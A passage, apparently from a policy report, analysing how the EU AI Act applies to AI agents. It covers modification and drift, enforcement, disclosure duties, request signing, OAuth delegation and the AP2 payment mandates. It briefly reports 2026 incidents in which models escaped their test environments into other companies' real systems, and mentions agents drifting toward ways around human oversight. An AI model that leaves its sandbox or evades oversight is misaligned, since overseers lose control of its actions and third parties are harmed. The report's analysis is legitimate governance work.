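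| The agent accumulates memory across sessions and starts to behave differently | Unclear; it depends on what the assessment covered and whether compliance suffers |
| The provider adds a tool, such as analysis of applicants' videos | Likely, if the tool brings risks that the assessment did not cover |
| The provider replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the assessment planned for it and how performance changes |
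| An employer starts to use a recruitment agent for promotions | Likely, if the assessment covered only outside applicants |

Some changes look like routine maintenance but still affect people's chances. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how a recruitment system weighs its criteria. This changes which applicants reach the shortlist, even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the retailer regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

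Schnurr would generally exclude routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of them amounts to one. Such a check would suit agents well because their providers often change instructions, tools and models separately. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject.

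### Drift that nobody can trace

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone updating it, which Nannini and colleagues call emergent behavioural drift. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, build up memory that gradually changes how it works, act beyond its documented uses, or develop ways around human oversight. In a study they cite, Rath found that deterioration in multi-agent systems can be measured but does not progress steadily, so existing monitoring may miss it.

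Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. A conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, and the provider has to know whether the agent is still within it. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, so without records of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, the provider cannot tell this normal variation from a lasting shift. They argue that the provider then fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

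The paper was wrong to call this "the current legal position" in April 2026, because the high-risk duties did not apply then and still do not. As far as those duties are concerned, a provider can lawfully sell such an agent today.

Their argument is stronger on the requirements themselves. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. A provider that cannot detect a lasting change in its agent's behaviour will struggle to show that its logs meet this requirement.

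Whether drift counts as a modification is less certain. The concept comes from product law, where a manufacturer installs an update on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues themselves see a mismatch between this concept and agents that change continuously, and a provider could argue that an agent with the same model, code and tools is still the same system. That argument might spare the provider a new conformity assessment, but it would not remove the separate duties to keep the agent accurate, robust and open to human oversight while in use.

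The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues recommend dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, continuous comparison of its behaviour with that in the original assessment, automatic alerts, and a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. The law firm Bristows gives similar advice and treats the assessed version as a baseline for dating and measuring later changes. A provider can also reduce the problem by limiting what the agent remembers.

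These measures make changes in the agent's components easy to trace. Changes in behaviour are harder to trace because, according to Nannini and colleagues, researchers have not yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents interact. Their conclusion is best read as a warning about agents with long-term memory and poor records. Most high-risk agents with a fixed set of tools and limited memory should be able to comply.

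### When several companies' agents are involved

The division of duties works best when a failure clearly began with one company. Schnurr describes a hospital with systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that improves its estimates for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but it may perform worse because the scores it now receives are on a different basis from those used to test it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification.

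Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. They think the Act relies too much on providers disclosing information to one another, which does not help when each company knows only its own part. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, notes that companies have no mechanism for sharing what they find.

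As evidence of the danger, Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. The language models Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Both models are now old. The experiment also concerned attackers who deliberately combine models, so it is better evidence about misuse than about agents that meet by chance.

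Investigators may struggle to establish what happened. In 2025 research by Zhang and others, also cited by Nugteren, the best AI method identified the agent that caused a failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases, which suggests that the logs were often ambiguous.

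Reporting is also split between authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems normally report to national authorities. If a failure results partly from the model and partly from the agent's design, each authority may receive only part of the account. Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each company can see. Model providers would document known interaction risks and disclose what they have not tested, while agent providers and deployers would test in their own settings. This seems sensible for companies that have a contract with each other, but it helps less when agents meet on the open internet.

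### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office has a new exclusive power to supervise agents that run on their provider's own model, but this power does not usually cover the companies that buy those agents. If a French retailer buys a recruitment agent that Google built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office supervises Google and the French authority supervises the retailer. If a start-up had built the agent on Gemini, a national authority would supervise the start-up, and the AI Office would supervise Google only as the model's provider.

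This power does not cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months.

The amendment also reduces the split in incident reporting. Under the new Article 75(1a), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider of a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office reports serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Reports about the model and the agent therefore both go to the Office when one company makes both, but they remain separate when the agent runs on another company's model.

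When supervising these systems, the AI Office can demand access to them and explanations of how they work, order companies to preserve data, and inspect and seal business premises. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides that there was a breach. It can also close a case by making the company's promises legally binding. These powers expire five years after the breach, or five years after a continuing breach ends.

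The Act sets these maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Main duties of system providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but in the first three rows it is the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies. For agents under its supervision, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can fine the companies responsible for those agents for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions that are not on the list national authorities use. A company that makes both the model and the agent therefore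 faces somewhat wider exposure to penalties than one that builds on another company's model.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, several AI models accessed real systems outside their test environments during testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had broken into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported similar incidents, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

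In an earlier case, OpenAI models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required. The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. Its power to punish an omission that began in May may depend on whether the breach continued after that date.

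It is also debatable when such an event counts as a serious incident. The definition in Article 3(49) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unauthorised access to another company's computers does not automatically fit any of these categories. The Code of Practice partly closes this gap, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have committed to reporting cyber incidents.

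The Commission says its existing powers are sufficient. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more resources and political support.

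Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models still in testing. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". Article 3(3) supports this doubt because it defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research and testing done before a model is placed on the market.

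That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr explains that Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. A model that unexpectedly leaves a simulated environment does not obviously fit this definition, so the exclusion might still apply. Schnurr also finds that the Act provides a regulated procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems but not of general-purpose models.

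The Commission has the better case on duties to prevent and report harm. If systemic risks counted only from the day of release, a provider could ignore the period in which the 2026 incidents happened. A recital to the Act also supports the Commission's position, since a company's purely internal use of its own model can be exempt only if the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's case is weaker on market measures, because a company cannot recall a model it never released.

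Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin objects that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another one. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the safety problem.

By September, the Commission had begun enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on how providers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor the models after release. The unit that Stan describes as responsible for the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect.

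## Telling people that an agent is acting, and for whom

Ana's colleague received an email from an AI agent and may have taken it for a message from Ana. Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers this situation by requiring providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk tier.

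The duty falls on the provider, so it also protects people who deal with an agent that someone uses privately. Nobody has a deployer's duties for Ana's agent, but the company that sold it must still make sure it identifies itself. Providers of free and open-source agents have the same duty.

The European Commission approved draft guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, which would apply once it had formally adopted them in all languages. By early November, it described them as adopted and had posted 23 language versions.

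### When the duty applies

Under the European Commission's guidelines, Article 50(1) applies if four conditions hold:

- **The system is an AI system.** A traditional out-of-office reply is not.
- **The provider intends it to interact.** The system must be capable of a two-way exchange of information or actions. Either side can start the exchange, and one message with one reply is enough.
- **The interaction is direct.** An agent that sends its own emails interacts directly. If an employee uses AI suggestions to answer a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee.
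- **The other party is a natural person**, meaning a human being. Someone who answers on behalf of a company counts.

Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives providers the same four conditions, an early sign that national authorities will follow the guidelines.

A provider cannot avoid the third condition just by giving people the option to review what the agent writes. Someone must have properly reviewed the message and sent it as the main correspondent, as Ana does when she reads a draft and presses "send". If she instead once ticked a box that lets the agent send whatever it writes, the agent is interacting directly with the recipient.

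### What the Commission expects of agents

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers agents that can interact with their users or with other people while carrying out a task, for example by making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. The provider must design such an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will interact with. When they cannot, the Commission wants them to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The legal publisher Conventus Law, writing about the May draft, described this as a shift from disclosure where interaction is certain to disclosure where it is plausible. The provider of an agent with mailbox access therefore cannot excuse a missing notice by saying that it did not foresee a particular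 email.

The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. The Commission specifically mentions steps at which the agent relies on output from other AI systems. Although Ana chose to use an agent, she might otherwise believe that a person had checked a hotel recommendation from another company's agent, and approve the payment.

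Providers can choose the form of the notice. The Commission's examples include an AI label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a machine-readable mark that the person cannot see or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but riskier situations call for reminders, including when people need to keep control of an agent's actions. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI system when asked.

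### Exchanges between machines and obvious cases

Article 50(1) protects people, so the Commission excludes background calls between AI systems, including agents, if their output is not intended to reach a person. Ana's agent could query an airline's pricing agent repeatedly without giving notice. But paragraph 31 still applies to an agent that works with other agents if those agents interact directly with people, so a provider cannot avoid the duty to give notice by having a second agent write the emails.

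The Act also makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission limits this to cases where there is almost no doubt, and the provider must show that the exception applies. General awareness that agents exist is not enough. The provider must also consider everyone the system can foreseeably reach, and cannot rely on the exception if that group includes children, elderly people or others who are less likely to recognise AI.

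A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception. If the same product could also email customers about a bug, its provider would have to assess whether the exception applies to those customers too. A consumer booking agent probably cannot use the exception even for its own users, because anyone can buy it.

A further exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime. It will rarely matter for agents that act for private users.

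### The email and the web form

The email to Ana's colleague appears to meet all four conditions. The agent is an AI system, it wrote to a person, and Ana did not review the message. The only doubt is about the remaining condition, two-way exchange, which is clearly met if the agent also reads replies. If it can only send notifications, its provider could argue that no exchange is possible, although the Commission includes AI messages that prompt a human response.

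A sufficient notice could be one line at the top of the email: "An AI agent wrote and sent this email on behalf of Ana." If the agent used Ana's own account, her address already showed whom it was acting for but also made the email look like her own work, so the AI label matters more than her name. If the label is missing, the provider, not Ana, is in breach. Letting users turn it off would be risky, because the provider must ensure that people are informed no matter who uses the system.

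A booking made through a web form is harder to assess. Software usually processes an airline's form, so no person is on the other end and Article 50(1) probably does not apply. At a small guesthouse, however, the owner may read and answer each request. A provider of a general travel agent must expect both cases. It could instruct the agent to identify itself in the form's comments field, if there is one, and in any live chat.

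Some forms have no comments field. The agent could send a signal to the website's software, but the Commission does not accept an invisible mark as notice to a person. The guidelines offer no specific solution for this case. The agent could identify itself in its first message to the owner, although by then the owner has already read the request.

### Whether the Act requires an agent to name its user

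Article 50(1) requires that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". It does not mention the person the system acts for. The wording is the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, so lawmakers did not add a duty to identify that person when they amended the Act that month. Conventus Law notes that the Commission considered including agentic concepts in the amendment but decided against it.

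The guidelines provide some evidence against the wider duty. Paragraph 35, which sets out the content of the notice, covers only the artificial, non-human nature of the other party. The Commission's published answers to common questions also describe the duty for agents simply as informing people that they are interacting with AI. Paragraph 31 justifies naming the user by the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability, which is a good policy reason but does not refer to any words in the article.

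The best argument for the Commission's position is based on the article's purpose. The guidelines cite the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) for the aim of reducing impersonation, deception and fraud. Suppose an agent tells a shopkeeper that it is an AI and asks about stock and prices, but does not mention that a competitor sent it. The shopkeeper knows the caller is a machine but still cannot make an informed decision about what to tell it.

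Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act addresses the risk that someone mistakes a machine for a person. Hiding whom a caller acts for is a different risk, because a human caller could do it too. Other laws, such as those on unfair commercial practices, deal with some other kinds of deception. The article's purpose is relevant to how clear a notice must be, but it is a weak basis for requiring the notice to also identify whom the agent acts for, especially when authorities can fine a provider for leaving that out.

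Article 50(1) therefore probably doesn't provide a sufficient basis for the duty to name the user. It better supports the duty to disclose the use of AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, since it requires providers to ensure such disclosure through design. Law firms nevertheless present both as requirements. William Fry writes that the guidelines give the article a "decisively agentic reading", and Stephenson Harwood tells clients that an agent acting autonomously must disclose on whose behalf it acts. Following this advice is prudent because national authorities will use the guidelines, but a provider fined only for leaving out the user's name would have a good case in court.

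### Accountability and the user's privacy

Knowing who is behind an agent helps people who deal with it. The colleague can ask Ana whether she meant to send the email. A seller can check whether the customer wants the order before shipping it, and someone who receives a threat or a false statement knows where to complain.

Users lose some anonymity if their agents must say whom they act for. Ana can walk into a shop and ask a price without giving her name. If her agent has to name her in every enquiry, sellers could record what she looked at and use it when they set a price. The problem is more serious when an agent asks a clinic about a treatment or a lawyer about divorce.

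Paragraph 31 does not specify whether the agent must name its user or may say only that it acts for "a private customer". The latter should be enough for general enquiries. The agent could give Ana's name when it makes a booking, or when its message would otherwise appear to come from her. A business that uses an agent has a weaker claim to anonymity, and its name is often more useful to the other party.

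Knowing the user's name also does not help much when the product is faulty. If an agent sends the same unwanted message to a thousand guesthouses on behalf of a thousand customers, only its provider can correct the fault, but paragraph 31 does not require the agent to name its provider.

### How an agent can identify itself to a website

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their IP address and their user-agent string, a short text in which a program states what it is. As Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain, anyone can copy a user-agent string, and IP addresses on rented cloud servers are difficult to link to a particular company. Meunier works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their proposal, part of a project known as Web Bot Auth, has agents sign their web requests. For Ana's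 flight, it would work like this:

1. The agent provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Ana asks for a flight, and the agent prepares a request for a page on the airline's site.
3. The agent adds three lines of data to the request. One gives the address where the provider publishes its keys. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key used, and the times at which the signature was created and will expire. The last is the signature itself, made with the private key.
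4. The airline's server fetches the public key from the stated address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the airline can attribute the request to that address. It can then admit, limit or block the agent under its own rules.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not identify Ana or prove that the agent is harmless or authorised to buy anything. If the signature covers only the name of the website, someone who intercepts it can reuse it there until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also warn that a key tied to one individual could be used to track that person.

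An agent may therefore need both to sign its requests and to give the notice that paragraph 31 calls for. The signature points to the company behind the agent, and only the website's software can see it. The notice is meant to identify the user in a way that a person can understand.

Several companies already sign requests from AI agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* confirms that ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial in which Google signs only some of its agents' requests, and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses too. Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* announces a preview of signing for agents that businesses run on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon also plans separate keys for each customer, which would bring the signature closer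 to showing who is behind an agent.

The signing method has been a published web standard since February 2024, but the protocol for applying it to agents is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had taken up the draft by September 2026. Using the protocol is voluntary, and a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a machine or is hiding something.

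Other proposals would add information about the agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) would support pseudonymous keys as well as certificates and signed delegation. With a pseudonymous key, a shop could recognise a returning agent without learning the user's name.

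The Commission also suggests EU Digital Identity Wallets, which are apps that store officially recognised electronic documents. These documents include attestations, which are signed statements about someone or something. An attestation could confirm an agent's identity and what its user has authorised it to do. In principle, it could also confirm that an identified adult is behind the agent without revealing their name. The Commission mentions similar wallets for businesses, but these were still a proposal in July 2026. It cites no agent that uses either kind of wallet.

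| Means | Status | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or spoken notice | In use | Nothing by itself; the recipient has to trust it |
| User-agent string | In common use | Very little, because anyone can copy it |
| Signed web request | In use at OpenAI, partly at Google, in preview at Amazon | Someone with a key published at the stated address signed the request |
| Published agent card | Draft | What the operator states about its agent |
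| Wallet attestation | Suggested by the Commission | The issuer vouches for the stated identity or authority |

Payment credentials serve another purpose, since they show what a user has allowed an agent to spend.

### What deployed agents do

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI.

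Few agents identified themselves to websites either. Seven had published, stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used user-agent strings similar to Chrome's and home or local IP addresses. Browser Use advertised that its agent could browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

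The Index found some agents that websites could recognise, so Leon Staufer went too far when he told the University of Cambridge that website operators "can no longer distinguish" between human visitors, legitimate agents and bots that copy content. A Chrome-like user-agent string is weak evidence of concealment. Meunier and Major explain that an agent may present itself as a common browser so that pages display correctly. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent that identified itself as Chrome but also carried OpenAI's signature. A home IP address is weak evidence too, because an agent that runs on the user's own computer would have one anyway.

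The Index measures documentation, and its researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may tell people they are AI even though their developers have not documented it. The data also date from seven months before Article 50(1) began to apply, so they do not show how many providers now comply.

Staufer and colleagues report that platforms for building business agents generally leave it to their customers to tell people about the AI. This can be lawful if the customer builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name, because the customer is then the provider. But if the platform supplies a finished agent under the platform's name, Article 50(1) places the duty on the platform, which cannot meet it merely by telling customers to add a notice.

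## How a user gives an agent permission to act and to pay

A signed web request can show an airline which company's agent is visiting, but not what Ana has allowed the agent to do. People use the word "consent" for at least three kinds of permission, and Ana gives each one to a different party.

| Permission | Who receives it | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent | "Book a refundable flight for under €300" | Sets the task in ordinary language |
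| Access | The service that holds her account | She connects her mailbox to the agent | Makes certain tool calls possible |
| Payment authorisation | Her bank or other payment provider | She approves a card payment in her banking app | Lets the bank charge her |

Any of these can exist without the others:

- **An instruction without access.** Ana asks the agent to email the airline but has never connected her mailbox. The tool call fails.
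- **Access without an instruction.** She connected her mailbox so that the agent could find booking confirmations, but the connection also permits sending. The agent can then write to her colleague, although she never asked it to.
- **Payment authorisation without a matching instruction.** Her banking app asks her to approve €740 and she taps "approve" without reading the amount. The bank has her consent to a purchase that contradicts what she told the agent.

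Consent to the use of personal data is a separate matter with its own legal test.

### How an agent gets access to an account

Many agents get access through OAuth, the standard behind the screens on which people let one app use their account with another. OAuth lets a user grant limited access without handing over a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, applies OAuth to agents. Under the version of 28 July 2026, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Ana would connect her mailbox like this:

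1. The agent's software contacts the mail server without a token. The server refuses the request. Its reply shows where to obtain permission and, usually, which scopes the software needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
2. The software finds the authorisation server, which asks users for approval and issues tokens. It identifies itself there, preferably with a web address where its maker publishes details about it.
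3. The software creates a one-time secret and opens a page in Ana's browser. The request specifies the mail server and the scopes.
4. Ana signs in and approves. The authorisation server sends a temporary code back through her browser.
5. The software exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.
6. The software attaches the token to every request. The mail server must check that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this mail server.

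MCP makes this procedure optional. A tool that runs on Ana's computer should instead take its credentials from the computer's settings, so she may never see an approval page for it.

### What a token limits and how to revoke it

A token limits which actions the agent can take, on which server, and for how long. These limits are usually much less specific than an instruction. Permission to send mail covers a message to Ana's colleague as well as one to the airline. Permission to make bookings has no €300 limit unless the booking tool's operator has built one in.

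Permissions can also accumulate. If a task needs a scope that the token lacks, the server's reply lists what is missing and the software requests a new token. Under MCP, the software should request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, links this to long tasks that need more privileges as new information comes in. Under MCP, software should also request only the scopes it needs, but an agent that sent one email on Monday may still be able to send email on Friday.

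The authorisation server sets how long a token lasts. It may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again. The agent may therefore keep its access even after a one-hour access token expires.

To revoke access, Ana would normally open her email account's settings and remove the agent. Deleting the agent's app may not be enough, because the tokens can remain valid. OAuth has a separate standard for revoking tokens, but MCP does not list it among the standards it builds on, and leaves the workings of the authorisation server to its operator. Cancelling a refresh token prevents the agent from using it to get new access tokens, but the current access token may keep working until it expires if the mail server checks only its signature and expiry date. Revoking access also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

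### Chains of delegation

An ordinary access token shows a service that an app may use an account, but not necessarily that the app is an AI agent or whom it acts for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues aim to let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action requires.

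South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, with linked tokens. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A delegation token refers to both and states what the agent may do and when that permission expires. A website can check the signatures and follow the links from the agent back to the person. South and colleagues consider this similar to how a calendar app already gets access to a calendar, but they think agents' autonomy calls for more care.

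If Ana's agent asks another company's agent to find hotels, the hotel agent needs its own credential. It can't simply reuse Ana's token, because MCP servers are not allowed to accept or pass on tokens issued for another server.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent research, describes credentials that use cryptography to stop anyone from widening a permission when passing it on. If Ana's agent is allowed to read her calendar for June, it can give the hotel agent access to one week in June but not to July. The agent could still pass on the whole month when a week would do, because the choice of how much to share may depend on a language model.

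Checking each permission separately can also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions. One design in the review, Bounded Agents, tracks a session's history, scope and budget, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It could stop an agent from messaging a reseller after opening a passport scan, even if Ana had allowed it to open files and send messages.

Revoking permission also gets harder. In VERA, another of the designs, a user can cancel a single delegation, but a shared agent keeps its access while another independent chain of permission remains valid. If the hotel agent received Ana's permission both directly and through her travel agent, she would have to cancel both.

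### A payment protocol in detail

A seller that accepts an order from an agent wants evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase and its price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, signed records of what a user has allowed. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to the payments company Eco. It replaced the original intent, cart and payment mandates with two types, each of which can be open or closed. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which is continuing to standardise it.

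AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page redirects an agent, so it treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable items and sellers, the agent's public key | The user, or the agent provider after the user approves | Seller |
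| Closed checkout mandate | The seller's signed offer, identified by a hash | The same if the user is present; otherwise the agent | Seller |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on amount, payee, payment method or date; the agent's public key | The user, or the agent provider after the user approves | Wallet or other credential provider, card network, seller's payment processor |
| Closed payment mandate | Exact amount, payee and payment method, and the hash of the offer | The same if the user is present; otherwise the agent | Wallet or other credential provider, card network, seller's payment processor |

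A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. The same hash appears in both closed mandates, so nobody can attach Ana's payment to a different order without detection.

If Ana is present, she approves the final offer and the agent needs no open mandates. If she wants the agent to buy a ticket while she is asleep, the purchase goes as follows:

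1. The agent drafts the limits and the trusted surface displays them. Ana confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface creates the signed open mandates.
2. The agent searches for a flight. The airline returns a signed offer with the items and the total.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with Ana's limits. It releases a payment credential for this purchase only if every limit is met.
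5. The airline compares its offer with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that offer.
6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

A checker that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. It can then ask for Ana to return and approve the final purchase herself.

Preventing a second purchase is harder. AP2 relies on ordinary code around the agent to stop it from using one open mandate for two orders at once. Wallets and networks may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If these safeguards fail, permission for one €300 purchase could lead to two. Lan and colleagues have suggested an addition to AP2 that enforces single use, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes its own protocol for checking authority.

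### What a mandate proves in a dispute

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and matches the receipts to the mandates. If these checks pass, the records count under AP2 as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The records can show that someone approved a limit of €300, that the airline offered a ticket for €740 and that the agent accepted it.

How well the records prove that Ana approved the limits depends on whose key signed the open mandates. Under AP2, Ana can sign with her own digital credential, perhaps held in a wallet on her phone, or the agent provider can show her the limits and then sign with its own key. The provider's signature is its statement that she approved. An airline that trusts the provider may accept that statement, but it is much weaker evidence in a dispute between Ana and the provider.

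A valid mandate also does not prove that the limits match Ana's instruction, because the agent drafts them. For example, the maximum amount could be in the wrong unit. AP2 defines it as a whole number of cents, so €300 becomes 30000, but an example in AP2's documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that misread the unit could turn €300 into €3 or €30,000. The trusted surface should reveal such a mistake if Ana reads it.

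AP2 does not specify who bears a loss. It leaves others to set the dispute procedure and how long companies must keep the records.

### Other schemes and their adoption

Several large companies have built schemes for other parts of the purchase. *Provable Authority* describes Visa's scheme as a way to authenticate agents to merchants and the OpenAI–Stripe protocol as a standard for checkout.

| Scheme | Main function |
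|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google, now at FIDO) | Records what the user allowed and what the agent bought |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Lets a seller verify the agent |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Gives an agent a card token tied to that agent, in place of the card number |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Standardises checkout between an agent and a seller |

The schemes overlap, but they can be used together. For example, a seller could use Visa's protocol to recognise Ana's agent and AP2 to check her limits. Stripe's payment tokens for agents also restrict the seller, the amount and the time, but such a token is not the same as a signed record of what the user approved.

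Use of agentic payments is growing from a low base. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) described EU deployments in March as pilots. In September, the Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) still found a small market share and mostly early-stage products. The US consumer market seems to be moving faster. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) relays Meta's announcement that 10 million people in the US downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. It also notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July.

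None of these figures measures how many purchases carry a signed mandate. AP2's FAQ still places full delegation of purchases to agents in the "near future", and its sample programs use simulated payment companies.

Banks often lack the information that a mandate would give them. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November. EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, is developing a way to share that information (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

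### When EU law treats a payment as authorised

The main EU law on payments is Directive (EU) 2015/2366, known as PSD2. It treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form the payer and the payment provider agreed. The UK has kept this rule in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*.

For most online payments, the provider must also apply strong customer authentication (SCA). The payer has to prove their identity with at least two independent elements from different categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The provider must also link the authentication to the specific amount and payee.

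This suits a purchase that Ana approves on the spot. It fits an open mandate badly, because the final price, and perhaps the seller, is not yet known when she approves it. If she approves a €300 limit with her fingerprint, that identifies her but does not link her approval to an exact payment. Her bank may therefore ask her to authenticate again when the agent buys. AP2 lets the bank, the wallet or the seller request this further check from the user.

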